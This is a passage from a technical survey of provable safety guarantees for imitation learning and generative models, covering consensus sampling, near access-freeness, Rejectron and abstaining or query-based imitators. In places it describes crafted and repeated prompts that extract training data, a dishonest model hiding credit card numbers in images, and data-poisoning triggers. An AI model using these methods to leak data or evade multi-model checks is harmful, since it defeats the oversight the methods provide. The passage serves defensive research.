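Training a separate safe model for each work would be far too expensive. If each work appears in only one record, two models are enough:

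1. Split the records into two halves that share no work.
2. Train one model on each half. Call their distributions *q*₁ and *q*₂.
3. For each prompt *x*, give every reply *y* the probability min{*q*₁(*y*|*x*), *q*₂(*y*|*x*)}/*Z*(*x*), where *Z*(*x*) is the sum of the minimums over all replies.

Whichever half contains a work, the other model never saw it. The minimum is never larger than *q*₁ or *q*₂, so the combined model is at most 1/*Z*(*x*) times as likely as either of them to give any reply. *Z*(*x*) equals 1 minus the total variation between the two models on that prompt, so

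*k*(*x*) ≤ −log₂[1 − TV(*q*₁, *q*₂)].

Suppose a clerk's error put an approved lethal dose into one half of the pharmacist's archive. The model trained on that half approves 30% of such requests, and the model trained on the other half approves 0.1%. The lower of the two models' probabilities is 0.001 for approving and 0.7 for withholding, which add up to 0.701. The combined model approves 0.001/0.701, or about 0.14%, of such requests.

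If a work may appear in up to *m* records, training one model on each of *m* + 1 shards guarantees that at least one model never saw it. If the models have no reply to a prompt *x* in common, *Z*(*x*) is zero, and no distribution has a finite max-divergence from both.

Vyas and colleagues tested a variant on small images, after adding many copies of two pictures to the training data. The variant draws from a model trained on everything and rejects any output that is more than 2^500 times as likely under that model as under one of the two half-data models. None of 2,000 sampled images copied either picture, and the rule rejected only 3.5% of outputs. They estimate that a safe model would reproduce a given image with a probability of about 2^−7680, so even a 2^500-fold increase would leave copying extremely unlikely.

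In a test on text, the bound for the larger pair of models averaged 0.228 bits per token, about 7% of the entropy. At that rate, a 500-token reply could be at least 2^114 times as likely as under the safe model. This could still rule out copying a long passage if the safe model gives that passage a probability far below 2^−114. Lethal approvals are not nearly that improbable, and the bound does not rule out an error that the safe model makes once in a million times (about 2^−20).

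### Crafted and repeated prompts

The bound also depends on the prompt, and an attacker can search for a prompt where it is weak. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Aloni Cohen, 2026) constructs a training method that stores each work under a description of its ideas. Given that description, the model trained on the work returns it with certainty. The other model spreads its probability over all possible texts and gives this one a probability of, say, 10^−30. The minimum of the two models' probabilities is then zero for every other text, so dividing by *Z*(*x*) makes the combined model return the work with certainty.

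This is consistent with the theorem. On that prompt *Z*(*x*) is 10^−30, so the bound allows the combined model to be up to 10^30 times as likely as the safe model to return the work. The theorem's bound depends on the prompt, and no single useful bound holds for all prompts.

Even a fixed *k* doesn't protect against repeated prompts. In Aloni Cohen's second construction, the safe model answers every question with a fair coin flip, while the served model slightly favours the true value of one bit of its training data. With *k* = 0.1, it can give the right bit 53.6% of the time. A user who repeats the question roughly 1,050 times and takes the majority answer will be right about 99% of the time, and can recover the whole dataset by doing this for each bit.

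In an experiment, Li, Shen and Kawaguchi attacked an image generator by prompting it repeatedly and keeping the output closest to a protected picture. This raised the attack's success rate from 0.40% to 13.64% with the picture's original caption, and from 8.52% to 77.36% with optimised prompts. Aloni Cohen notes that they fixed the share of outputs to accept instead of the threshold, so the theorem doesn't directly cover their experiment, but still considers the results strong evidence of a weakness.

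Repetition matters less when a single reply does the harm. If each reply has at most a one-in-a-million chance of approving a lethal dose, the chance that any of a thousand replies does so is at most one in a thousand. The bound for single replies doesn't cover harm that someone assembles from several harmless replies.

Aloni Cohen's remedy is differential privacy, which adds randomness to training so that removing any one record barely changes how likely training is to produce any given model. This limits each record's influence on the results of anything a user later does with the model, including asking the same question a thousand times. Differential privacy would limit the damage from the clerk's error, but it can't add a refusal that is missing from the archive.

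### Staying close to one trusted model

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026) uses a single trusted model, trained only on openly licensed text. At each token, the method starts from the trusted model's distribution and moves towards a stronger model's distribution until the KL divergence from the trusted one reaches a budget. The token budgets add up to a bound on the whole reply that holds for every prompt. Across six pairs of models, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the stronger and the trusted model.

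The total budget can be too large to rule anything out. Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, proves that if the trusted model gives an event a probability of e^−*S*, a budget of *S* nats or more allows the event to happen every time. At He and colleagues' setting of 3 nats per token, a 200-token reply has a budget of 600 nats. The median *S* for a protected 50-token passage was about 160 nats, and *S* is 13.8 nats for an approval to which the trusted model gives a one-in-a-million probability.

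A budget below that threshold can also be weak if it limits KL divergence. Under a KL budget of 1.4 nats, the probability of a one-in-a-million event could rise to about 13%, while a max-divergence budget of the same size would keep it to about four in a million.

Vijayavallabh recommends drawing *n* complete replies from the trusted model and serving one of them, chosen by any rule. The system can serve a reply only if at least one of the *n* draws produced it, so the probability of serving it is at most *n* times its probability under the trusted model. With 64 draws, a one-in-a-million risk becomes at most 64 in a million, whatever the prompt or the length of the reply. But no number of draws helps if the trusted model can't do the task. The developer also has to trust that one model in every context, which brings back the original problem.

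### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, don't require the developer to know which model to trust. The developer needs *k* models whose probabilities the system can read, and chooses two numbers: *s*, the number of models assumed to be safe, and *R*, the maximum number of rounds. For each prompt, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and draw a reply *y* from it.
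2. Compute the probability that each of the *k* models gives to *y*.
3. Accept *y* with probability (average of the *s* smallest) / (average of all *k*).
4. If step 3 rejects *y*, start again from step 1. After *R* rejections, abstain.

The algorithm is therefore unlikely to accept a reply that only one model gives a high probability. It never needs a test for whether a reply is harmful.

Let *U* be any set of unsafe replies, and call a model's probability of giving a reply in *U* its risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that, on every prompt, the system's risk is at most *R* times the mean risk of the *s* safest models.

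The chance that a round proposes *y* is the average of all *k* models' probabilities for *y*. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that average and leaves the average of the *s* smallest probabilities. For each reply, the *s* smallest probabilities sum to no more than the probabilities from any fixed set of *s* models, including the *s* models with the lowest risk. Summing over all replies in *U* shows that the chance of one round returning a reply in *U* is at most the mean risk of those *s* models. Over *R* rounds, the chance is at most *R* times that mean.

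The same cancellation gives the abstention rate. For each reply, take the average of its *s* smallest probabilities, and let *Z* be the sum of these averages over all replies. Each round accepts a reply with probability *Z*, so the system abstains with probability (1 − *Z*)^*R*.

Suppose three models approve a lethal dose with probabilities 0.9, 0.001 and 0.002, and the developer sets *s* = 2 and *R* = 10. The two safest models have a mean risk of 0.0015, so the theorem limits the system's risk to 0.015. If approving and withholding are the only replies, we can also work out the exact risk:

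| Proposed reply | Probabilities under the three models | Average of smallest two | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.9, 0.001, 0.002 | 0.0015 | 0.301 | 0.5% |
| Withhold | 0.1, 0.999, 0.998 | 0.549 | 0.699 | 78.5% |

*Z* is 0.0015 + 0.549 = 0.5505, so the system abstains with probability 0.4495^10, or about 0.03%. It approves the dose about 0.27% of the time, well within the bound of 1.5%. Picking one of the three models at random would approve it 30.1% of the time.

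With *s* = 1, the algorithm uses only the smallest probability any model gives each reply, much as Vyas and colleagues do with two models. The guarantee then holds if just one model is good, and the bound falls to 0.01. But *Z* drops to 0.101, and the system abstains 34% of the time. Its actual risk rises to about 0.65% because it goes through more rounds before accepting a reply.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that the algorithm makes the best possible trade-off between abstention and risk. Any other way of combining the same probabilities has either a higher abstention rate or a higher worst-case ratio of its risk to the mean risk of *s* models.

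#### Testing it on hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on images with a credit card number hidden in them. Nobody can reliably detect a good encoding by looking at the image, but an ordinary model gives such an image a much lower probability than the model that encoded the number does. The test used three sources for each of 30 prompts: two ordinary ones and one that always hid a number.

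Picking a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time, but consensus sampling with *s* = 2 never returned one. Consensus sampling abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. The test used only 30 prompts, so the true rate of hidden numbers could be as high as 12%.

This was an easy case because both ordinary sources sampled from the same model, so they agreed on the probability of every image. The dishonest source gave its own image a probability of one and every other image zero. *Z* is then almost exactly one half, and the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, which fit the results. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check. It doesn't show how often independently trained models would agree.

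The algorithm also limits a dishonest model's leaks to an average of log₂(*R* + 1) bits per reply. With *R* = 10 this is about 3.5 bits, so leaking a 67-bit number would take about 20 replies. As with near access-freeness, the leaks add up over repeated prompts.

### Removing the abstentions

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns a reply. After *R* rejections, it shortlists the rejected replies with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each of these, it adds up the probabilities from the models most likely to produce it, and it returns the reply with the largest total.

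In its tests with a minority of unsafe models, the new method had a "safe rate" of 83%, compared with 20% for ordinary consensus sampling. The safe rate is the share of runs that end with a reply from a safe model, so every abstention lowers it. Ordinary consensus sampling abstained in 72% of runs, so only about 8% ended with a reply from an unsafe model, compared with 17% for the new method. When the unsafe models colluded, these shares were about 16% and 32%. A reply from an unsafe model isn't necessarily harmful, but these results don't show that answering every time is safer.

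The proof has a related gap. The new bound adds a term equal to (1 − *Z*)^*R* times the chance that the final step returns something unsafe. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* treats this term as negligible because *Z* is above zero. But if *Z* is 0.001 and *R* is 10, the system reaches the final step 99% of the time. In the paper's tests, ordinary consensus sampling used all its rounds in 72% to 83% of runs, so the term was not negligible there.

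The final step can favour a dishonest model. Suppose one of three models gives a single harmful reply a probability of one, while the two good models spread their probability over many wordings. With *s* = 2 and *R* = 2, if both proposals fail and one of them is the harmful reply, the method returns it, because no other candidate has as high a probability under any model. Abstaining when both proposals fail would prevent this.

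### Are enough models good in every context?

The guarantee for consensus sampling holds on every prompt, but it's only useful on prompts where at least *s* models have low risk. These can be different models on different prompts, so the developer needs enough good models in each context, but no single model has to be good in all of them.

If two of the three models are within total variation distance *t* of the pharmacist on some prompt, and the pharmacist's risk there is *h*, then the system's risk is at most *R* · (*h* + *t*). If *R* = 10, *t* = 0.01 and the pharmacist never approves lethal doses, this bound is 10%. Consensus sampling doesn't reduce *t*, so the developer still needs some reason to think *t* is small on that prompt.

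Training gives evidence about averages, but little about whether models fail together. Suppose consensus sampling needs two good models out of three, and each model is bad in 1% of contexts. If the errors are independent, two or more models are bad in about 0.03% of contexts. If all three models fail in the same contexts, the figure is 1%. It can reach 1.5%, higher than any single model's failure rate, if each pair of models fails together in a different 0.5% of contexts. Even with independent errors, an attacker could look for the 0.03% of contexts where two or more models are bad.

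Models that learn from the same pharmacist can fail together. If the archive never includes the rare drug combination, every model might learn to approve it. If all three approve it 90% of the time, they agree perfectly, so consensus sampling rarely abstains and also approves the dose 90% of the time. The theorem still holds, but its bound of *R* times 0.9 is greater than 1 when *R* is 2 or more, so it doesn't limit the probability of approval.

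Suppose instead that one model has data showing the pharmacist refusing the combination, and approves it only 0.1% of the time. With *s* = 2, the other two models outweigh it. The system is more likely than not to answer in each round, and 82% of its answers are approvals. With *s* = 1, the system uses the informed model's low probability of approval, and only about 1% of its answers are approvals. A minimum protects rare knowledge better than a majority does. This is also a reason to take a minimum over hypotheses about the human, as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda do. But a minimum also lets a single bad model block good answers.

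Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against planted triggers than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. An attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than *k* − *s* models, whereas some jailbreaks already work on many models from different developers. But triggers can also spread through shared data. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant one, and several developers could collect the same documents from the web. Splitting the data into three shards might help, because each shard would hold about 83 of those documents and the attack failed with 100. But an attacker could plant three times as many, and the split would also divide the pharmacist's few records of rare drug combinations.

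*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) gives some evidence about shared errors by studying panels of language models that discuss medical questions until they agree. Counter-evidence overturned 14.0–26.5% of wrong agreements, compared with 3.3–5.5% of correct ones, so most wrong agreements remained. Unanimity therefore doesn't prove that an answer is correct. The models in consensus sampling may share fewer errors than these panels did, though, because they don't discuss their answers, and discussion can itself produce agreement.

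### Models that differ too much to agree

To avoid shared errors, a developer could use models from different companies, with different data and training methods. But models that differ more also agree less on harmless replies, so the system abstains more often.

Kalai and colleagues measure agreement by overlap, which for two models is 1 minus the total variation distance between them. With three models and *s* = 2, if two safe models have an overlap of at least 0.2, then *Z* is at least 0.1 and the abstention rate with *R* rounds is at most 0.9^*R*. Guaranteeing a rate below 1% takes 44 rounds, which also raises the limit on risk to 44 times the safe models' mean risk.

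Overlap can be far lower than that for long replies. On the routine request, the pharmacist and the imitator differed modestly, with one approving 90% of the time and the other 80%. If two models differ this much at every token, and the tokens are independent, their overlap over 500 tokens is at most 0.6%. If the system's three models all differed this much from one another, it would abstain more than 80% of the time with *R* = 10, even if all three were perfectly safe.

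Real text is probably more favourable than this, because its tokens aren't independent. A model that starts a reply in one style usually continues in it, as Kalai and colleagues point out, so small differences in style need not keep adding up. But they also note that Vyas and colleagues found little overlap between language models, even ones trained with identical methods.

Models overlap much more when replies are short and restricted. If the pharmacy system first decides only whether to approve or withhold, models that give nearly the same probabilities to those two options have an overlap close to 1, even if they would have explained the decision differently. Kalai and colleagues also suggest letting several large models write short hints for a small model, which then writes the reply. This should raise the overlap, but if all the large models give the same wrong hint, it could still mislead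 the small one.

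## Can an imitator be safe on arbitrary inputs by declining some of them?

Consensus sampling abstains when its models agree too little. A single imitator can also abstain, by declining any request for which its training data don't determine how to respond. If it always did so, it might be safe on every input, including inputs that an attacker writes, but it is hard to do this without also declining nearly everything else.

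*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the first guarantees of this kind for general classes of rules. It covers yes-or-no answers, so the pharmacist either approves a request or withholds approval. The guarantees assume realizability and that the pharmacist follows a fixed rule. The deployment inputs may come from any distribution, or from an attacker.

### Why the imitator has to see the deployment inputs

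To be safe on arbitrary inputs, an imitator must decline some of them, because its training records may not determine the right answer. If every record concerns one drug, for example, the records can't determine the answer for another. But declining requests by a rule fixed in advance isn't enough. If the imitator still answers a useful share of requests, it will probably get at least one of them wrong, and an attacker who finds that request can send it repeatedly until nearly every answer is an error.

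Thousands of copies of the request look unusual, even though a single copy may not. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore let the learner look at a whole batch of deployment inputs, without the human's replies, before it answers any of them. The same problem can arise without an attacker. A classifier trained on lung scans made before 2019 might not flag any single COVID-19 scan as unusual, although a cluster of similar new scans would be suspicious.

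In their simplest example, the pharmacist approves doses between some minimum and some maximum, and the imitator knows neither limit. If the records include approvals, the imitator can avoid all errors by approving anything between the lowest and highest approved doses, refusing anything beyond the nearest refused dose on either side, and abstaining in the two gaps.

If the records contain only refusals, the approved range could lie in any gap between refused doses. The imitator can abstain in every gap that contains more than *k* deployment requests and refuse all other requests. The approved range fits inside a single gap, so the imitator makes at most *k* errors. Without the deployment requests, it couldn't know which gaps to abstain in.

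### Rejectron

The general algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Fit an ordinary classifier *h* to the *n* training records.
2. Look for another hypothesis *c* that agrees with *h* on every training record but disagrees with it on as many as possible of the deployment inputs that remain.
3. If they disagree on more than a fraction ε of the batch, reject every input on which they disagree, and return to step 2.
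4. Otherwise stop, and use *h* to answer the remaining inputs.

Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, it answers at most a fraction ε of the batch wrongly, because the pharmacist's true rule is one of the candidates in step 2. If that rule still disagreed with *h* on more inputs than that, the algorithm would have continued.

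Rejectron also rejects few ordinary requests. It never rejects a training record, because *c* and *h* agree on all of them. Only a few hypotheses define the rejected region, and a region that simple is unlikely to miss all *n* records yet contain many new requests from the same source. If the batch is as large as the training set, the share of ordinary requests rejected is at most about

(2*d*/(*n*ε)) · log₂(2*n*),

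where *d* is the VC dimension, the measure of complexity used for groups of patients above. A smaller ε means fewer errors and more rejections. The two bounds are equal when ε is about √[(2*d*/*n*) · log₂(2*n*)].

With *d* = 10 and *n* = 100,000 records, both bounds are 5.9%. They hold even if the attacker knows the records, the classifier and the algorithm, and rewrites the entire batch. Without distribution shift, standard learning theory gives an error of order *d*/*n*, which is much smaller than √(*d*/*n*). But Goldwasser and colleagues construct classes for which no learner can improve on √(*d*/*n*) by more than a constant factor, even with unlimited deployment inputs. Halving both bounds therefore takes about four times as many records.

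The batch also has to be large. The pharmacy would need 500 days to collect 100,000 new requests, and it can't keep patients waiting that long. With 200 records and a day's batch of 200 requests, the bound would be 93%. Delay is less of a problem for a website that checks its images once a day, because it can remove an offensive image after it appears.

The same algorithm works for inputs drawn at random from a new distribution. Call the training distribution *P* and the deployment distribution *Q*. In PQ learning, the learner must ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that

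(rejection rate on *P*) + (error rate on *Q*) ≤ ε

for every *P*, every *Q* and every rule in the class. An error is a wrong answer, so abstentions don't count as errors. The definition limits rejections on *P* because no useful limit on *Q* is possible when the two distributions have nothing in common. If they overlap, the rejection rate on *Q* is at most the rate on *P* plus the total variation between them. In the specialist ward that distance is about 1%, so an imitator that rejects 5% of ordinary requests would reject at most 6% there.

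### A test with copied letters

Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight handwritten lower-case letters. An attacker took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies, changing a single pixel slightly in each. SelectiveNet, a leading abstaining classifier at the time, does not use the test batch to determine where it abstains. Its error rate was 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.78% in the test with copies. Half of that test was ordinary letters, so the second figure presumably covers only the copies.

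The paper's method, a simplified relative of Rejectron, trained a second classifier to tell the test batch from the training images and abstained on images that clearly belonged to the test batch. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters. When the new inputs were capital letters instead of copied mistakes, SelectiveNet also did well, with an error rate of 0.81%. Examining the test batch seems to matter most when someone is targeting a known weakness.

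### What the guarantee averages over

Rejectron's bound limits the share of the batch that the imitator gets wrong. If every request in the batch is the same, that share is either zero or 100%, so any bound below 100% means the imitator must either answer correctly or abstain. This per-context guarantee holds for any set of training records, however rare the context was in them. Only the limit on rejected ordinary requests can fail, with probability at most δ.

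In a mixed batch the guarantee is much weaker. A bound of 5.9% allows 5,900 errors in 100,000 requests. The rare drug combination appears only about ten times, so the imitator could approve the lethal dose every time and stay within the bound. An attacker who sends the combination once amid ordinary traffic is therefore harder to stop than one who sends it all day. Setting ε below 1/*n* would rule out even one error, but the bound on rejections would then exceed 100%.

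A developer might instead treat each request as its own batch of identical copies. The imitator would answer only if every hypothesis that fits the records gives the same answer, and under realizability it would never be wrong. But Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, point out that this rule can make it abstain on every input, even when nothing has changed since training.

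The spike from the discussion of uniform accuracy shows why. Suppose the pharmacist approves every combination of dose, weight and kidney function except possibly one. Any new combination could be the exception, so the cautious rule never answers a new request. Rejectron would answer a batch of different requests, because each possible exception affects only one of them. This makes it more useful, but it risks one error, which in this example could be approving the lethal combination.

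These results also depend on realizability. If the best hypothesis errs on 1% of requests in both training and deployment, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can guarantee that errors and rejections both stay below about 3.5%. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the trade-off between rejections and errors explicit. Its method rejects roughly 1/*R* of training inputs, and its bound on deployment errors includes *R* times the training errors. *R* resembles the constant *C* in the coverage bound, but that bound assumed coverage, whereas this method rejects inputs until a similar inequality holds.

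A cruder option is to reject the whole batch whenever it looks different from the training data. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows how to turn an efficient method for doing this into one for PQ learning, even though PQ learning sounds much harder because it requires choosing which individual inputs to reject.

### Stopping partway through a task

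An imitator that acts over many steps may need to stop partway through a task. Goel and colleagues extend Rejectron to such tasks with an algorithm called SeqRejectron. It needs recordings of the human in the training environment that show both states and actions, and recordings of the same human in the new environment that show only states. Dashcam footage from a new city, for example, shows the road but not the driver's steering.

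The algorithm has two goals, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the imitator rarely stops in the training environment. Soundness means that in the new environment, until it stops, the imitator performs only slightly worse than the human would. The task is to achieve both, since an imitator can be perfectly sound just by always stopping or perfectly complete just by never stopping.

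For a deterministic human, SeqRejectron collects every policy that matches all the training records. It picks one of them to act and a small set of others as validators. It stops at the first step where any validator disagrees with the acting policy.

At least one validator has to disagree with the acting policy before that policy departs from the human. Nobody knows which of the matching policies is the human's, so this must hold whichever it is. If the validators may be late on a fraction ρ of runs, about 1/ρ of them are enough. The proof treats the choice of validators as a game. Suppose an opponent draws a rival policy from some distribution, and the developer draws *K* validators from the same distribution. By symmetry, each of these *K* + 1 policies is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the acting policy on any given run. The rival is therefore strictly first with probability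 at most 1/(*K* + 1).

The developer doesn't know the opponent's distribution. But the minimax theorem, a standard result about two-player games, implies that there is one way of drawing validator sets that does as well against every rival. The number of validators doesn't depend on the length of the task or the number of policies.

Running Rejectron separately at each step would need a number of runs that grows with the square of the task's length, which SeqRejectron avoids. With *n* runs from each environment and *N* policies, its stopping rate and extra loss, as a share of the largest possible loss, shrink like √(ln *N*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. Length has no separate effect as long as one policy covers all the steps.

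For a million policies, 100,000 runs from each environment and δ = 1%, the theorem requires 216 validators. It limits the stopping rate to 6% and the extra cost to about 25% of the largest possible cost. With the same numbers, the log-loss theorem limits the loss for a deterministic demonstrator to about 0.15% in an unchanged environment. The limit is therefore much looser when the environment can change arbitrarily. It is also still an average over runs, so a disaster in one run in 10,000 would fit easily within either limit.

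Real people act partly at random, so two good models of a person will differ slightly at every step. SeqRejectron therefore adds up these differences along the run, measured as squared Hellinger distances, and stops when the total passes a threshold. Goel and colleagues prove that if the learner's acting policy must belong to the given class, keeping both the stopping rate and the extra loss below ε can require on the order of 1/ε³ labelled examples, even for single-step tasks. Halving ε then takes at least eight times as many examples, compared with four times for a deterministic demonstrator. Part of their algorithm's bound grows faster, like 1/ε⁵, and nobody knows whether that is necessary.

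They also tested a simplified version on a simulated lunar lander, with 30 full recordings in still air and 30 state recordings in wind. The exact construction was impractical, so they used a heuristic to choose three validators. With a suitable threshold, the lander almost never stopped in still air but reliably detected the wind.

The state recordings are a demanding requirement. The human must already have worked in the new environment, so the method can't protect patients on a ward's first day. Old recordings also can't represent an attacker who arrives later. If each context is the whole history so far, as in the pharmacist's correspondence with a doctor, a recording of the contexts contains all the earlier replies.

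### When an attacker inserts requests

Many systems must answer each request before they see the next. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, study a stream in which ordinary requests come from a fixed distribution and an attacker inserts any number of others. The imitator can't tell which are which. For each request, it answers or abstains, then learns the pharmacist's answer, which the attacker can't change. Every wrong answer counts as a mistake, but an abstention counts against the imitator only if the request was ordinary.

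*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for an imitator that knows the distribution of ordinary requests. In the earlier example of a dose cutoff, the imitator guesses on doses in the uncertain range as long as an ordinary dose is reasonably likely to fall there, and each mistake cuts the range's probability by at least a quarter. It abstains only once an ordinary dose has less than a 1-in-*T* chance of falling in the range, where *T* is the length of the stream, because a request there then probably comes from the attacker. Over 100,000 requests, the algorithm makes at most 40 mistakes, whatever the attacker does, and wrongly abstains no more than twice on average.

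A hospital would rarely know the distribution exactly. When it doesn't, Yu and Blanchard's algorithm, AbstainBoost, makes at most about *T*^(3α) mistakes and *T*^(1 − α) wrongful abstentions, ignoring complexity and logarithmic factors, for any α the developer chooses from 0 to 1/3. In November 2026, Blanchard and colleagues reduced the limit on mistakes to about *T*^α, with *d* · *T*^(1 − α) wrongful abstentions, and proved that this trade-off is the best possible up to constant factors. If both kinds of error are weighted equally, the limit on each is about √(*dT*). In the cutoff example, this setting guarantees at most about 2,150 mistakes in 100,000 requests, compared with 40 when the distribution is known.

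These guarantees assume that the attacker chooses the inserted requests in advance. If the attacker can react to the imitator's answers, both works have results only for classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers.

The lower bound is discouraging for a hospital that can't tolerate a single mistake. Yu and Blanchard show that, even for a very simple class of rules, an attacker can force any learner either to make at least 1/32 of a mistake in expectation over the whole stream or to wrongly abstain at least *T*/2 times on average. Near-certain safety can thus mean declining half of all requests, even though the declined requests are all ordinary.

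### A failure detector for surgical robots

In practice, developers often watch for signs of failure and stop the imitator when they appear. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on successful demonstrations to predict what a robot's camera should show a few frames later, given its recent images and commands. A detector raises an alarm when the actual image is too unlikely under that prediction.

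They tested it on four tasks that resemble parts of surgery, two in simulation and two on a real robot. The 320 failures covered 20 types, including dropped objects, frozen cameras and simulated blood on the lens. Using the camera on the robot's wrist, the main model detected 95.6% of failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. Over four training runs, the averages were 93.4% and 4.7%. Detection came an average of 0.98 seconds after a failure began.

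The detector's conformal threshold limits the chance of a false alarm in a successful run, provided that future successful runs resemble those used to set it. It does not guarantee that the detector will catch failures, because the researchers set it using only successful runs. The main model missed about 14 of the 320 failures, and a new type of failure could be harder to notice. False alarms become a larger problem as the imitator improves. If only one run in 1,000 failed, a false-alarm rate of 2.5% would produce about 25 false alarms for each real one, and surgeons might start to ignore the alarms.

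### Is declining harmless?

An imitator can safely decline an input only if some default action is safe in that context. A self-driving car can usually pull over, but not in the middle of a junction. If the pharmacist would have approved an urgent antidote, an imitator that declines may do as much harm as one that approves a lethal dose. Rare contexts are again the hardest to judge, since a default that works in ordinary situations may fail in an emergency.

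Several of the guarantees leave out the harm that abstaining can cause. SeqRejectron's soundness guarantee counts harm only until the imitator stops. Goel and colleagues therefore also analyse a version in which the human takes over and later harm counts too, including when the imitator stops just after making a situation unrecoverable. In the model with inserted requests, abstaining on those requests carries no penalty. Blanchard and colleagues' example is a processor that guesses a program's next step to save time, and loses only that saving if it waits. Ignoring an attacker is similarly harmless. But a genuine request from a new ward would also fall outside the ordinary distribution, and abstaining on it could harm a patient who is waiting for the answer.

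Kalai and Kanade put a fixed price α on each abstention, where a wrong answer costs 1. Their algorithm chooses where to abstain by minimising the largest total cost under any hypothesis that fits the records. Its expected cost per request is at most

α · (total variation between training and deployment) + 2*d* · log₂(3*n*)/*n*.

This avoids the slower √(*d*/*n*) rate because it doesn't separately limit rejections of ordinary requests. With *d* = 10, 100,000 records and α = 0.1, the bound for the specialist ward is 0.0046, far below the loss of 0.1 from always abstaining. But if a lethal approval is a million times worse than a phone call to the doctor, always abstaining has a loss of only 0.000001 per request. The second term alone is 0.0036, so for errors that serious the theorem doesn't show that answering any requests is better than always abstaining.

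Wrongful rejections may also be concentrated on a few people. Rejectron's limits on wrongful rejections and errors are both averages. If children make 5% of ordinary requests, a limit of 5.9% allows the imitator to reject every request from a child. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that abstention could harm groups with little training data, both through unequal rejection rates and by giving developers an excuse not to collect more. They advise against PQ learning where the developer could gather representative data instead.

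How an imitator recovers after stopping can matter more than how well it detects trouble. *Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) returns a robot to an earlier safe state and lets it try again. This raised the average success rate on six tasks from 18.3% to 76.7% when a person deliberately disrupted the robot's work, although the detector caught only half of the natural failures in towel folding. When the robot backed up only until the warning signal cleared, it succeeded in 20.8% of runs, because it was still on the path that had led to the failure.

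## Does asking the human when plausible models disagree protect every history?

When no default action is safe, the imitator can ask the human, if available, to choose the action. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe an imitator that does this when plausible models of the human disagree. Because a context here is the whole history so far, their guarantee has to hold in situations that have never occurred. Their imitator has no separate training phase. It can start with no data, learns whenever the human acts, and asks less and less often.

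### How the imitator chooses

The imitator needs a finite or countable list of models of the human, each of which gives a probability to every action in every history. Each model also has a prior weight, the imitator's initial degree of belief in it, and these weights add up to 1. At each step, the imitator works as follows:

1. Update the weights. A model's posterior weight is proportional to its prior weight times the probabilities it gave to the actions the human chose. Actions that the imitator chose itself don't count.
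2. Rank the models by posterior weight. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. This is the top set, and it has at most 1/α members.
3. For each action, find the smallest probability that any model in the top set gives it. Take the action with that probability.
4. With the leftover probability, θ, query the human.

Suppose three models predict how the pharmacist would answer a request for the rare drug combination, and α is 0.05, which puts all three in the top set:

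| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Smallest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior weight | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| Approve | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Withhold | 0.1 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.1 |

The imitator never approves the dose itself. It withholds approval with probability 0.1 and asks the pharmacist with probability 0.9. An ordinary Bayesian imitator, which averages the models by weight, would approve the dose 63% of the time. Vyas and colleagues rescale such a minimum to sum to 1, whereas here the remaining probability is the probability of asking the human.

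Randomness in the human's behaviour doesn't cause queries by itself. If all three models give a 90% probability that the pharmacist approves a certain routine request, the smallest probabilities across the models are 0.9 for approving and 0.1 for not approving. These add up to 1, so the imitator copies that behaviour without asking.

The share of lethal doses the imitator approves depends heavily on α. At α = 0.15, Model C drops out of the top set and the imitator approves 0.1% of lethal doses. At α = 0.5, only Model A remains, so the imitator approves 90% of them and never asks the human.

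If Model C is right, the pharmacist withholds approval every time. Model A gave that answer a probability of only 0.1, so two queries cut Model A's weight from 0.7 to about 0.02, too low to stay in the top set at α = 0.05. The imitator then withholds approval 99.9% of the time without asking the pharmacist.

### The bound in a single history

Write *x* for the history so far and *h*(*a*|*x*) for the human's probability of action *a*. Let *m*(*a*|*x*) be the total probability of *a*, whether the imitator or the human chooses it. Suppose the top set contains the true model of the human. The smallest probability in the set can't exceed the true one, so the imitator takes *a* by itself with probability at most *h*(*a*|*x*). Queries add θ · *h*(*a*|*x*), because the human then chooses as usual. Therefore

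*m*(*a*|*x*) ≤ (1 + θ) · *h*(*a*|*x*).

Since θ is at most 1, the system is never more than twice as likely as the human to take any action, so the max-divergence is at most ln 2. The system never takes an action that the human would never take. Its probability of taking an action can reach the bound of 1 + θ times the human's. If Model A is right, the pharmacist withholds approval 10% of the time, and the system withholds it with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which is 1 + θ times as often.

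This argument doesn't depend on how likely the history is or on who caused it. Someone who writes a hostile prompt can trigger a query, but can't get an approval that the pharmacist would never give. The protection also covers the first lethal request.

### Keeping the true model in the top set

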